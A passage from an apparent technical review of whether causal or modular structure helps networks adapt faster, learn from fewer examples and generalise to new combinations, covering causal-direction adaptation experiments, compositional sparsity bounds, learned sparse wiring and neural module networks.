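They can disagree when the effect changes. The umbrella example shows why. In the wetter climate, the probability of rain was 0.5, and the probability of an umbrella was 0.9 on rainy days and 0.1 on dry ones. Because both variables have only two values, each distribution needs just one parameter, the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). This is 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 2.2 for 0.9 and about −2.2 for 0.1.

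Suppose that one of two things happens next. Either the climate becomes wetter still and it rains on 90 per cent of days, or the resident starts to carry an umbrella on 90 per cent of days whatever the weather. The log-odds then change as follows:

| Log-odds of | At the start | Rain on 90% of days | Umbrella on 90% of days, whatever the weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Causal model* | | | |
| rain | 0 | 2.2 | 0 |
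| an umbrella, given rain | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| an umbrella, given no rain | −2.2 | −2.2 | 2.2 |
| *Reversed model* | | | |
| an umbrella | 0 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| rain, given an umbrella | 2.2 | 4.4 | 0 |
| rain, given no umbrella | −2.2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Squared distance, causal** | | **4.8** | **19.3** |
| **Squared distance, reversed** | | **12.0** | **14.5** |

The causal model is much nearer to its target than the reversed model when the climate changes, but the reversed model is nearer when the resident's habits change. In that second case, the causal model has only one number to relearn and the reversed model has three, but the one number has to move by 4.4, from −2.2 to 2.2, while each of the three moves by 2.2. Because the distances are squared, one move of 4.4 counts as much as four moves of 2.2. By the guarantee above, the causal model would need about a third more examples than the reversed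 model.

Le Priol and colleagues give a general formula for changes of this kind, which make the effect independent of its cause:

δ<sub>causal</sub> − δ<sub>reversed</sub> = (N − 1)(‖s* − c‖<sup>2</sup> − R<sup>2</sup>).

Here s* is the list of scores for the effect's new distribution, and c and R depend only on the distributions before the change. The causal model is nearer if s* lies within distance R of c, and the reversed model is nearer if s* lies further away. In the umbrella example R is zero, so the reversed model is nearer for every new probability of carrying an umbrella except one half, where the two models tie.

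Other starting points favour the causal model more. If the resident had originally carried an umbrella on half of dry days instead of a tenth, the causal model would be nearer whenever the new probability was between about 0.63 and 0.90.

Simulations with N = 20 confirmed that the wrong model can learn faster. Le Priol and colleagues first drew P(A) and each row of P(B | A) uniformly from all possible distributions. The causal model adapted faster after changes to the cause, and the reversed model did after changes to the effect. The causal model's advantage was larger, so it was faster on average over five changes of each kind.

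That average is weaker evidence for the causal model than it seems. The distribution of the effect is a weighted average of 20 random rows, which makes it nearly uniform, while the distribution of the cause is usually uneven. An observer could therefore guess which variable was the cause before anything changed. Bengio and colleagues had drawn their distributions in the same way. When Le Priol and colleagues used a different method that gave both variables the same range of distributions, the causal model had only a slight advantage after changes to the cause. Neither model had a consistent lead after changes to the effect, or on average across both kinds of change.

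A third kind of change shows most directly that the number of scores that must change can be misleading. Suppose the effect's mechanism changes for only one value of the cause, as if the resident's habits changed only on rainy days. With 20 values and one score for each, the causal model has 20 scores to change and the reversed model has 420. But the squared distances are similar, and in the simulations the causal model had at best a slight advantage.

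Distance has its own weakness because it depends on how a model encodes its distributions. For normally distributed variables, Le Priol and colleagues proved that, with one standard choice of parameters, the reversed model's distance is never shorter than the causal model's after a change to the cause. With the parameters their training algorithm used, this was usually but not always true. In their simulations, the causal model adapted slightly faster after changes to the cause, and the two models adapted equally fast after changes to the effect.

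The causal model does not always adapt fastest, even with two variables and the correct graph. The claim that it adapts fastest when the cause changes still holds, and there is a proof for variables that take a fixed set of values. How useful this is in practice depends on which mechanisms usually change, and the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is only that few of them do.

### Adaptation speed as a clue to the graph

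Bengio and colleagues wanted to use the difference in adaptation speed to discover causal direction. Their learner initially gave the two directions equal probability, then raised the probability of whichever model predicted better while adapting. When the changes were to the cause only, the probability of the right direction came close to 1 within 500 rounds. Le Priol and colleagues' results imply that the same procedure could settle on the wrong direction if the changes are to the effect instead.

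Li, Hestness and colleagues (*Efficiently Disentangle Causal Representations*, 2022) found a simpler signal of causal direction that requires no adaptation. They train one model to predict B from A and another to predict A from B, then check how much each model's error rises on the new data. If P(B | A) has not changed, the first model's error should hardly rise. In 100 runs with ten-valued variables, this comparison identified the right direction every time after 3 iterations, while the method based on adaptation speed needed 33.

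The older method was wrong more often than right in its first few steps. Li and colleagues suggest that the reversed model may have adapted faster at first because it had more parameters to update, which is the opposite of what the counting argument predicts. The counterexample also applies to their own method, because it assumes that P(B | A) stays the same. A change in the resident's habits would break that assumption.

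### Ten or twenty variables

With only two variables, a change can hardly be sparse. Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models*, used artificial data with 10 or 20 variables and known causal graphs. In each test, they replaced one variable's mechanism with a uniformly random choice among that variable's possible values. The models then had to predict each variable from the others.

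Every model consisted of one small network per variable. The six training schemes differed in which variables each network could use as inputs and in how it was trained:

| Scheme | Inputs to each variable's network | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | all other variables | fit the data |
| Meta-learned | all other variables | perform well after one adaptation step |
| Causal | its direct causes | fit the data |
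| Anticausal | its direct effects | fit the data |
| Causes and effects | both | fit the data |
| Learned causal | its causes in a learned graph | fit the data and infer the graph from interventions |

Scherrer and colleagues call the first two schemes monolithic and the other four structured. But all six use a separate network for each variable, so even the monolithic models are divided by variable. The comparison is about the choice of inputs and does not include an ordinary dense network that shares weights across all variables.

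Before adaptation, the causal models predicted better than the monolithic ones when training data were scarce. The gap was larger when there were more variables or fewer arrows between them. With about 1,000 training examples, the average scores were similar. The anticausal model did worse than the models that included true causes, so restricting the inputs alone did not give the full benefit.

The model that used both causes and effects had the best average score. An effect often helps predict its cause, as open umbrellas help predict rain, so a model that uses the effect should beat one that ignores it as long as nothing disturbs the effect. But when Scherrer and colleagues intervened on an effect, the networks that used it to predict its cause could fail badly, just as a rain forecast based on umbrellas would fail if someone ordered every umbrella closed.

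The average did not show this because each intervention altered only one variable, and most of the networks still received reliable information. When Scherrer and colleagues scored only the direct causes of the altered variable, the causal models kept their accuracy, while the others became much less accurate and more erratic. The overall average is therefore a poor way to judge a model whose mistakes have serious consequences in particular situations.

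In the adaptation tests, every model was first trained on 1,000 examples and then on small amounts of data from a new intervention. The structured models adapted considerably faster than the monolithic ones, which tended to overfit, fitting the few new examples at the expense of predictions on others. Training the monolithic model specifically for fast adaptation helped it relearn the altered variable, but it still adapted more slowly than the structured models.

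Within the structured group, the causal models adapted only slightly faster than the rest. Most of the gain in speed therefore seems to come from giving each network few inputs rather than from getting the direction of the arrows right. This supports the causal argument less than a comparison of only causal and monolithic models would suggest.

The changes inside the models fit the argument better. Adaptation produced large updates in many of the monolithic models' networks whose mechanisms had not changed, while in the causal models the updates were concentrated in the network for the altered variable. With enough training and adaptation data, updating every network had nearly the same effect as updating only the altered one, as the zero-gradient proposition predicts, because the gradients for unchanged mechanisms cancel out on average.

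With only a few new examples, the gradients do not cancel out, so some of the updates are just noise. Scherrer and colleagues reduced this problem by making larger updates to the networks that predicted the new data worse. This improved adaptation when new examples were scarce, especially in models that had also had little initial training. Knowing both the graph and where the change happened therefore helps more than knowing the graph alone.

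### When a model has to find the variables

In the experiments so far, the models received the causal variables as input. A model that learns from images receives only pixels. Moving one lamp changes thousands of pixels, so the change is sparse only for a model that already represents the lamp's position as a separate variable. The experiments did not test whether a model can find such variables from raw data and still adapt faster, or whether finding them takes more data than the faster adaptation saves.

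Bengio and colleagues tested a simple version of this. They mixed A and B by rotating them through an unknown angle, and their learner found the angle that undid the mixing. Li and colleagues' method also solved this problem, but it has only one unknown number. In this example, if the learner's two variables are equal mixtures of A and B, models of the two causal directions adapt equally fast.

Partial mixing can also do harm. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) observes that the features a model learns for a cause may contain information about its effect, because the two occur together in the training data. The model could then fail when someone intervenes on the effect, even if it has the correct graph, like the networks that used effects as clues.

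Methods for finding causal variables have strong theoretical guarantees but a poor record on real data. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three of them on a tunnel with a coloured light, two rotating polarising filters, a camera and several sensors. They controlled the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters, so they knew which five variables each method should find.

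No method consistently found the five quantities. One method received 60,000 images, including a set for an intervention on each quantity. On simulated images, the variables it learned matched the true ones with a score of 0.89 out of 1. On real images the score fell to 0.29, and five runs gave five very different causal graphs. Gamella and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to noise in the real images. A network trained on the correct answers could recover all five quantities, so the images did contain the necessary information.

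Many current methods encourage sparse graphs, which have few arrows, by penalising links between the variables they learn. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) defines the penalty as the sum of the absolute strengths of all the links. The adaptation argument instead assumes that few mechanisms change at a time, and Bengio and colleagues point out that this is a separate assumption. All the mechanisms in a graph with few arrows can still change together.

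Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024), in *SPARTAN*, built both assumptions into a world model, in this case a transformer that predicts the next state of each object in a scene. At every step, it selects which objects can influence which others, and training penalises these connections as long as predictions remain about as accurate as those of a fully connected model. For example, two distant billiard balls should have no connection until just before they collide.

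The training data came from many versions of each environment, with altered friction, gravity or other rules. The model learned a short list of numbers, called an intervention token, for each version. The penalty also covered connections from this token to the objects, which favoured explanations where a change directly affected few objects. To adapt to a new version, the model kept its weights fixed and searched for a token that fitted five recorded sequences.

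In a version of the game Pong and in a physics simulation, this model adapted better than an ordinary transformer. For the kinds of change included in its training data, it was often as accurate after five sequences as when the researchers specified which change had occurred. It also recovered the true connections much more accurately. In Pong, it made about 1.5 errors per graph, compared with 6.4 for the transformer.

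This is the closest of these experiments to the missing test, but it does not isolate the effect of causal structure. The researchers supplied outlines of the objects, so the model did not have to find them. The ordinary transformer also had to adjust its weights, while the sparse one only had to find a token. A transformer with tokens but no penalty on connections might have adapted just as well. A third model, which used tokens with one fixed graph for all situations, adapted less well, but its predictions had also been worse before the change. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that a completely new behaviour, such as a ball that teleports, might not correspond to any token, in which case adjusting the weights would eventually work better.

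In other recent work on learned world models, *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that an agent that separates causal content from visual style improved its average score in a car-racing game from −43.0 to −13.1 after a little training on distorted images. Both scores are for the same agent, before and after that training, and a non-causal agent might have improved as much.

*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) reports that a model car needed about 40,000 steps to adapt from simulation to reality, but only 10,000 after an isolated change in how the real car moved. Smaller changes took less relearning, which fits the emphasis on distance. However, the paper has no second model with a different structure for comparison, so it can't show whether causal modules would have reduced either figure.

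*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares causal models with models that have no graph, but it tests them without letting them adapt. Both kinds of model predicted worse when the researchers rearranged the space in which the agents moved, which put the agents in unfamiliar positions. The error rose to about twice its original level, or about five times when the training data contained more exploratory behaviour.

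### Updating only the relevant part of a language model

Language models allow a different test of the idea that only part of a model needs to change. Researchers can locate the circuit for a task, train only its parameters, and compare the result with training the same number of parameters elsewhere in the model. If adaptation works as the causal argument suggests, training the circuit should give the best results.

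*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) tested training only the circuit to adapt models to languages with little training data. This was competitive with other ways of updating a small part of the model. But training randomly chosen parameters outside the circuit, or even those that seemed least relevant, also raised accuracy, sometimes by as much or more. The proposed explanation is that a model can adapt either by changing an existing mechanism or by using spare capacity.

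*MechSparse* (2026) reached a similar result with an eight-billion-parameter model. In its main test, on extracting information from text, choosing parameters by their causal effect on the model's behaviour worked better than choosing them at random, but no better than choosing the largest weights and slightly worse than choosing the parts with the strongest activity. The last two methods are simpler and don't require knowing what the parts do.

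These results are only indirect evidence against step 5, because a new language changes far more than one mechanism, and a circuit inside a model need not match any mechanism in the world. But they show that a large network can adapt efficiently through parts that had no evident role in the original task. The counting argument omits this possibility because it assumes that each mechanism has its own parameters and that a change in a mechanism can be learned only by changing those parameters.

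## How many examples a modular learner needs

The adaptation experiments used models that had already learned one version of a problem. If the right structure reduces the training a model needs, it should also help a model that starts from random weights.

"Less training" can mean fewer distinct examples, fewer training steps (updates to the parameters), or less computation. These can differ because a program can go through the same examples many times, and some steps take more computation than others. For instance, when Sheppard and colleagues shortened the delay before a network solved division modulo 97, they reduced the number of steps but kept the same set of training examples. Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Growth of Hierarchical Networks*, compared recurrent networks on a memory task and found that a modular network took less training time than an equivalent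 non-modular one, though this doesn't show whether it needed fewer examples. The modular network did well even when they trained only the connections between its modules.

### Why dividing a problem saves examples

A function that takes eight binary inputs and returns 0 or 1 has a complete table of 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 entries. If the entries are unrelated, a learner has to see every one. But suppose the function is a tree of seven smaller functions, where four each combine two of the inputs, two combine those results in pairs, and the last combines the remaining two results. Each smaller function has a table of only four entries, so the tree has 28 in total. With 16 inputs, the full table has 65,536 entries and the tree has 60.

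A learner gets only the final output, so it can't look up the 28 entries directly. There are 315 ways to arrange eight inputs in a tree of this shape, so an unknown arrangement adds about 8 bits to the 28. The total is at most about 36 bits, compared with 256 for an arbitrary table. A learner therefore needs little extra information when the arrangement is unknown, but it does have to search for the right one.

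Functions like this are compositionally sparse. *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann, 2026) defines a compositionally sparse function as one that can be computed by a graph without loops in which each step takes at most k inputs. As the function's total number of inputs grows, k stays fixed and the number of steps grows at most polynomially. A part here is a step in the computation and need not match a mechanism in the world.

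For functions of continuous inputs, the saving also depends on smoothness, written β. If β = 1, the output changes at most in proportion to the change in the inputs. Zhou and colleagues summarise two results from statistics. The first, from 1982, concerns smooth functions of d inputs with no further structure. As the number of examples n grows, the squared error of the best method shrinks in proportion to

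n<sup>−2β/(2β+d)</sup>.

The second, which Schmidt-Hieber published in 2020, concerns functions composed of smaller parts. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error shrinks in proportion to

n<sup>−2β/(2β+t)</sup>,

where t is the number of inputs to a part. If the parts differ, the one with the slowest rate determines the rate for the whole function. The number of inputs to each part has replaced the total number of inputs. With β = 1, a target squared error of 0.1 and all constants ignored, the formulas give:

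| Inputs that a learner must handle together | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100 |
| 4 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 100,000 |
| 16 | 1,000,000,000 |

So learning a tree of two-input functions takes about 100 examples, while learning an unstructured function of eight inputs takes 100,000. The tree's advantage grows as the allowed error shrinks, because halving the error takes 4 times as many examples for the tree and 32 times as many for the unstructured function.

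The constants can be large, so these figures do not predict how many examples a real network would need. The second formula also uses an effective smoothness, which can be lower than the smoothness of the part itself. A part's effective smoothness is its own smoothness β multiplied by the β of each later step whose β is below 1, because such steps can magnify small errors from the steps before them. For example, a two-input part with β = 1 that feeds through two steps with β = 1/2 has an effective smoothness of 1/4, so the formula gives 100,000 examples instead of 100.

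### What the guarantees assume about training

Schmidt-Hieber's guarantee applies to a sparse network that fits the training data nearly as well as the best network of its kind. The learner doesn't need to be told how the parts connect, because the best-fitting networks will reflect those connections. Qian and colleagues estimate that the number of examples needed to discover which inputs an output ignores grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The guarantee implies that this estimate can't be a limit on every learner, since one that always found a near-optimal fit would need fewer examples.

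But gradient descent may not find such a fit. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and Fiorito, 2026) proves error bounds for functions with any loop-free graph, using networks whose weights have a limited overall size. Zhou and colleagues point out that such guarantees still assume near-optimal training.

The assumption is strong because compositional sparsity is so broad a property. Huang and colleagues note that every function a computer can calculate efficiently has a sparse compositional form. This is because a program is a long series of operations on a few bits at a time. Ciphers are programs too, and cryptographers design them so that examples of their output give no practical help in working out the key. In the position paper *A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity*, Danhofer and colleagues (2025) therefore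 conclude that sparsity is necessary for representing a function efficiently but does not ensure that a learner can find the function from examples. They add that many important subclasses may still be learnable.

A learner can need few examples but a lot of computation, as a smaller case shows. Suppose there are 100 inputs, each 1 or −1, and the output is the product of three of them. There are 161,700 possible triples. A wrong triple matches a random example half of the time, so 30 examples would almost certainly rule out every triple but the right one. However, a learner that tested every triple would have to do many checks. Gradient descent gets little information about which inputs matter, because no single input or pair of inputs is correlated with the output.

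If the output is x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub>, the first input does correlate with the output. A learner that has found x<sub>1</sub> can look for its product with one other input, and then for a product of three. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes such functions, called staircase functions, as a proposed model of what deep networks can learn efficiently one level at a time. A problem made of simple parts can still be hard to learn if no part can be detected until the others are in place.

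### A theorem for modular networks

Boopathy and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, make the boldest claim for modular learners: that the number of examples they need does not depend on the number of input dimensions at all. They derive it from a model that is linear in its parameters,

ŷ(x) = φ(x)θ,

where x is an input with m dimensions, φ(x) is a fixed set of non-linear features of that input, and θ is the list of p parameters to learn. The output can be a complicated function of x, but because it is a weighted sum of the features, the expected error on new data can be worked out mathematically.

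Their first theorem concerns a learner without modules. To keep its error at a given level as m grows, it needs a number of examples that grows exponentially,

n ∝ c<sup>m</sup> for some c > 1.

Counting features shows why. If a function can take ten distinguishable values along each of its m input dimensions, describing it over the whole space takes on the order of 10<sup>m</sup> features, and the data have to determine the weight of each.

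The second theorem concerns a target that is a sum of modules,

y(x) = ∑<sub>j</sub> y<sub>j</sub>(U<sub>j</sub>x),

where each U<sub>j</sub> is a projection that compresses the m inputs into a smaller number b. Each module then needs on the order of 10<sup>b</sup> features, however large m is. Boopathy and colleagues conclude that a modular learner's sample complexity is independent of the dimension of the task.

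Their formula for the modular learner's error nevertheless contains a term in m. Each example supplies d output values, so n examples supply dn, and the term cancels only if dn is greater than p, the number of parameters. The derivation also assumes that p is greater than mb. Both conditions can hold only if

n > mb/d.

With a single output and modules that each read one direction of the input, a task with 1,000 dimensions would need more than 1,000 examples, and one with 2,000 dimensions more than 2,000. The requirement therefore grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, m, rather than staying constant, though this is far slower than exponential growth.

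The remaining dependence arises because a projection from m inputs to b numbers has mb entries, and a learner that doesn't know them has to estimate them from the data. Stronger assumptions would reduce how much the learner has to find out. If each module read b of the original inputs rather than arbitrary mixtures of them, the learner would only have to identify those b inputs out of m, which takes about b log<sub>2</sub> m bits or fewer. For a module that reads two inputs out of 1,000, that is about 20 bits instead of 2,000 unknown numbers.

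Finding the projections is also the main practical problem, since ordinary training often makes poor use of modules, as Mittal and colleagues found. Boopathy and colleagues therefore designed a learning rule that looks for good projections before the main training begins. For any choice of projections, one can calculate the smallest set of weights that fits the training data exactly. Its squared length is

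y<sup>T</sup>K<sup>−1</sup>y,

where y lists the correct outputs and K records how similar each pair of examples looks after the projections. Under the wrong projections, examples with very different outputs can look alike, and only large weights can tell them apart. The rule adjusts the projections to make the length small, after which ordinary gradient descent trains the network.

Boopathy and colleagues tested the rule on two kinds of task. In sine-wave regression, the output is a sum of waves that each depend on one direction of the input. They measured how many training examples a network needed to reach a set error. In Compositional CIFAR-10, each input combines several small photographs from a standard collection with ten classes, and the network has to classify all of them. Five photographs allow 100,000 combinations of classes and eight allow 100 million, so as photographs are added,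 a training set soon covers only a small fraction of the combinations. For this task, they measured accuracy after training on 1,000,000 examples.

The rule improved generalisation on both tasks, but only the sine-wave experiment directly measures how many fewer examples it needs. The other experiment compares accuracy after a fixed million examples, which does not show how many another network would have needed to reach the same accuracy. Boopathy and colleagues acknowledge that in practice their method does not remove the dependence on m.

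Both tasks have exactly the form the theorem assumes, a set of modules that work in parallel. But the function in the binary example is a tree, where some modules take their inputs from others, and a learner can't find those inputs by projecting the original data. Modular networks may also have little advantage on new examples that resemble the training data. When Qian and colleagues trained networks on tasks built by composing several functions, other designs did about as well as the modular one on familiar examples and fell far behind only on unfamiliar ones.

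### How much of the structure a designer must supply

A designer can avoid the search by building the known structure of a problem into the network. In *How Can Knowledge of a Task's Modular Structure Improve Generalization*, Patil, Taylor and Dovrolis (2025) asked how much of that structure the designer has to know. They compared networks on tasks with a simple, known structure. The networks ranged from a dense network, which assumes nothing about the task, to a hierarchy of modules that used the same module in several places. To build that hierarchy, the designer had to know both how the parts connect and which parts are the same.

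Sharing modules significantly improved learning efficiency and generalisation, and helped networks perform well with little training data. Patil and colleagues attribute these gains to more specialised modules and less redundancy.

The binary tree illustrates how large the effect can be. Knowing the wiring reduces the number of unknown entries from 256 to 28. If the learner also knows that all seven small functions are the same, only 4 remain, and each example gives evidence about the shared function from seven places in the tree.

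Ordinary training tends not to achieve this saving. Csordás and colleagues report that their networks learned addition twice, with each adder learning from only one of the two sums in every example. They describe a lack of data efficiency as one result.

Recurring parts are probably common. *Neural Sculpting* (Patil, Michael and Dovrolis, 2023) describes natural tasks as typically having sub-functions with separate inputs, whose results are used for several purposes higher in the hierarchy. This kind of reuse means calculating a value once and using it several times, whereas a shared module applies the same rule to different values. To share modules, a designer has to know where the same rule recurs, which a diagram of the connections would not show.

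### Dense networks on problems with hidden structure

Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how much of the possible saving a network obtains without being told the structure. They generate a function from a known graph, give the learner only inputs and outputs, and keep the graph for comparison. One of their targets is the tree of seven two-input functions described above, with continuous instead of binary values. In the main family of targets, half of each small function's variation comes from adding the effects of its two inputs and half from their interaction.

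The dense networks had four hidden layers of 32 units. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained networks of the same size after removing every connection that the target's graph did not require. These networks had the right connections from the start but still had to learn all their weights.

Every network trained for 64,000 steps, whether it had 512 examples or 32,768, so the comparison tests the effect of having more examples, not of training longer. At 32 examples per step, a network with the smallest training set saw each example 4,000 times. Zhou and colleagues summarise performance as the area under the learning curve, which they calculate by averaging the error over all training-set sizes, with equal weight for each doubling. A model that always gave the average answer would have an error of 1.

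The third column below is for a method that learns the wiring during training:

| Target function | Dense network | Learned wiring | Given the true wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate two-input functions, added together | 0.018 | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| Tree of seven two-input functions | 0.633 | 0.508 | 0.388 |
| Seven two-input functions, two of them used twice | 0.271 | 0.179 | 0.044 |
| 32 randomly generated graphs (average) | 0.268 | 0.197 | 0.111 |
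| One function of all eight inputs | 0.066 | 0.085 | – |

The true wiring cut the average error by 59 per cent on the random graphs and by 84 per cent where the target used intermediate results twice. Dense networks therefore miss much of the benefit of structure. Networks easily learn small functions of two inputs in isolation, so the parts themselves are not what makes the problem difficult.

On the tree, however, even the networks with the true wiring had an average error of 0.39 over training sets of 512 or more examples, whereas the simple rate calculation gave an error of 0.1 from a hundred examples. The constants that the calculation ignores evidently matter a great deal here, and the difficulty of training through several layers may too. Removing connections also changes how training starts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of knowing the graph.

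### Learning the wiring along with the weights

In Zhou and colleagues' own method, each unit has a position in a three-dimensional space, and two units in neighbouring layers connect only if they are within a fixed distance of each other. The weight the network uses for a connection is

weight = W × σ(R<sup>2</sup> − D<sup>2</sup>) if D < R, and 0 otherwise,

where W is an ordinary trainable weight, D is the distance between the units, R is the fixed radius, and σ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Gradient descent adjusts the positions together with the weights. If strengthening a connection would reduce the error, the two units move closer. If weakening it would help, they move apart, and once they pass the radius the connection disappears. It can return if other connections later pull the units back. Moving one unit affects many connections at once, so the network does not have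 to decide on each of them separately.

On the 32 random graphs, learned wiring reduced the average error by 27 per cent compared with dense networks, and it had the lower error on every graph. How many fewer examples it needs to match a dense network depends on how fast the error falls as examples are added. A 27 per cent lower error at every training-set size corresponds to 27 per cent fewer examples if the error is inversely proportional to the number of examples, and to 47 per cent fewer if it is inversely proportional to the square root of that number.

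The dense networks were also a weak baseline, since nothing in their training discouraged unnecessary connections. The best existing method on the random graphs, which removes and regrows connections during training, had an average error of 0.241. Learned wiring had an error 18 per cent lower. It performed about as well as networks given only the first level of the graph, which specifies which original inputs to combine with each other.

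The result was less certain on larger problems. With 16 inputs and 15 small functions, learned wiring beat the dense network on all 16 targets, and its average error was 32 per cent lower. But the dense networks' average was so variable that the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. The reduction was only 8 per cent compared with the best other method that was also not given the graph.

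Sparse wiring was not enough without the right connections. Performance on the compositional targets got worse when Zhou and colleagues fixed the units' positions at random or used a fixed random pattern of connections.

The learned connections partly matched the target's graph. Zhou and colleagues grouped nearby units into modules, matched these to the target's intermediate values, and compared the links between modules with those in the graph. On the tree with 32,768 examples, 68 per cent of the links they found in the networks were correct, and these covered 58 per cent of the true ones. Perfect agreement would be too much to expect, since several graphs can describe the same function. Better evidence comes from a second test, in which they replaced the activity that represented an intermediate value with activity from another example. For values early in the computation, the output then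 matched what the substituted value implied more accurately than it did in dense networks.

When the target was a single function of all eight inputs, the dense network did better than learned wiring, with an average error of 0.066 against 0.085. Such a target has no division for a method that favours sparse connections to find. When Zhou and colleagues added 24 irrelevant inputs, learned wiring overtook the dense network on this target too, and its lead grew on all the others. Part of its advantage in realistic problems may therefore come from ignoring useless inputs, which requires no division into modules.

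Zhou and colleagues also tested the method beyond artificial functions, on simulated physical systems such as pendulums, walking robots and arms that move objects. Each network had to predict how the system's state would change after an action, and was tested by running its predictions 16 steps ahead. With training sets of 8,192 to 524,288 observed transitions, learned wiring beat the dense network on 16 of 17 tasks. Across all seven methods it was compared with, it won 99 of 119 comparisons, tied 6 and lost 14.

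Most of the ties and losses came from robots with many joints and from tasks where a robot handles objects, in which many variables affect one another at once. This is what one would expect if the method works by exploiting sparse interactions, although nobody knows the true computation graph for these tasks. Zhou and colleagues chose the 17 tasks from 21 by criteria that did not involve their method. One criterion was that more data had to make a difference, so the results apply to problems where examples are scarce.

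The method needed fewer examples but did not reduce computation, because it calculates every possible connection before discarding the distant ones. Training took 32 per cent longer than for a dense network of the smaller size and 2 per cent longer than for the larger. The example counts also exclude a further 4,096 examples, eight times as many as the smallest training set contained, that every method used on the artificial functions to choose among 32 training configurations and to decide when to stop training.

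## Generalising to new combinations of familiar parts

A network that learns from few examples can still fail on inputs unlike any of them. If step 6 of the argument holds, the right structure should help there too. One test of this is compositional generalisation, which means succeeding on new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. For example, a network that has learned to recognise red squares and blue circles might then have to recognise a red circle. It has seen the colour and the shape, but never together. *Interaction Asymmetry* (2024) formally defines compositional generalisation for data generated from several separate concepts. Under this definition, a model must recover each concept from the training data, and still do so when the concepts' familiar values appear in arbitrary new combinations.

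In the example, the training data don't determine what the network should do with a red circle, because everything red was also square. Suppose the network scores each image by adding one number for its colour to one for its shape. If a red square scores 7 and a blue circle scores 4, a red circle could have any score. But if a third training image, a blue square, scores 5, then changing blue to red adds 2, so a red circle must score 2 more than a blue circle, which is 6.

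With ten colours and ten shapes, a learner that assumes each score is the sum of a colour part and a shape part can work out the scores of all 100 combinations from as few as 19. A learner that doesn't assume this may need to see all 100. Which combinations occur in training also matters. Each one links a colour to a shape, and the scores are all determined if these links join every colour and shape into one network. If the links form two separate groups, more images of the same combinations won't help. Success on new combinations therefore depends on both the combinations in training and the learner's assumptions about how parts combine.

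### Networks assembled for each question

Questions about images make a convenient test because each question specifies which parts to combine. In 2016, Andreas and colleagues introduced neural module networks, which assemble a network for each question from smaller trainable networks called modules. If the question is whether there is an A to the left of a B, one module can find the A, another the B, and a third can compare their positions.

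*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) tested such networks on images of five scattered letters and digits. The 36 characters and four spatial relations gave 5,040 possible questions about where one character was relative to another. In the hardest version, the training questions paired each first character with only one second character, which left 144 questions for training and 4,896 for the test. Easier versions paired each first character with up to 18 others. Every training set contained a million examples, regardless of how many different questions it included.

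The module network answered almost every new question correctly in the hardest version. Two of four general-purpose networks never learned the task properly, whatever the number of partners. Of the other two, FiLM, which uses the question to rescale the activity of an image network, got 35 per cent of the new questions wrong. MAC, which repeats one kind of unit and lets each repetition attend to different words, got 14 per cent wrong. Guessing would get 50 per cent wrong.

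But the module network did this well only when its modules were arranged as a tree, where the first two both read the image and the third combines their outputs. When Bahdanau and colleagues connected the same three modules in a chain, accuracy on new questions was barely above guessing, even with 18 partners in training. The chain learned easily when every pair appeared in training. It may have failed on new pairs because the second module in a chain works on the output of the first, so it learns to find B only after a search for one of B's training partners. In a tree, a module can learn to find B whatever the other character is.

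Division into modules was therefore not enough, since the chain had the same modules as the tree. Bahdanau and colleagues next tested whether training could find the right arrangement. They let a network choose between tree and chain, starting from different probabilities for the tree. The results for the hardest version were:

| Modules' weights | Initial probability of tree | Final probability of tree | Errors on new questions |
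|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each word | 0.1 | 0.08 | 32% |
| Separate for each word | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.6% |
| Separate for each word | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.2% |
| Shared, but rescaled for each word | 0.1 | 0.00 | 48% |
| Shared, but rescaled for each word | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.8% |
| Shared, but rescaled for each word | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.4% |

Networks that initially favoured the chain kept it, presumably because both arrangements can fit the training questions. In the second row, the network did well without settling on the tree. Its answers averaged the predictions of both arrangements, so confident predictions from the tree may have outweighed uncertain ones from the chain. The choice was also unusually easy because there were only two arrangements. Bahdanau and colleagues point out that harder problems have exponentially many, so even a 10 per cent initial probability for the right one would be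 very lucky.

In another experiment, they fixed the tree and let each module learn which words to respond to. The error rate averaged 27 per cent with one partner in training. With two partners, nine of ten runs were nearly perfect and one failed badly. With 18, all ten succeeded. A little more variety in the questions made it much easier for the modules to learn the right words.

### How finely to divide the modules

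Even with the right arrangement, a designer has to decide how much each module should do. A module could handle every attribute of an object, all colours, or only green. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix, 2021) compared these options on digits that varied in identity, colour, size and lighting, with 450 possible combinations, only some of which appeared in training.

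All the networks answered nearly every question about familiar combinations correctly. On new combinations, the best networks had one module for each group of related subtasks, such as recognising colours, and those with a single module for everything did worst. Accuracy differed by up to about 15 percentage points. Dividing the image encoder, the first stage of the network, mattered most, though designers usually leave it whole. Grouping may work well because it keeps colour separate from shape while letting the detectors for red and green share what they have in common.

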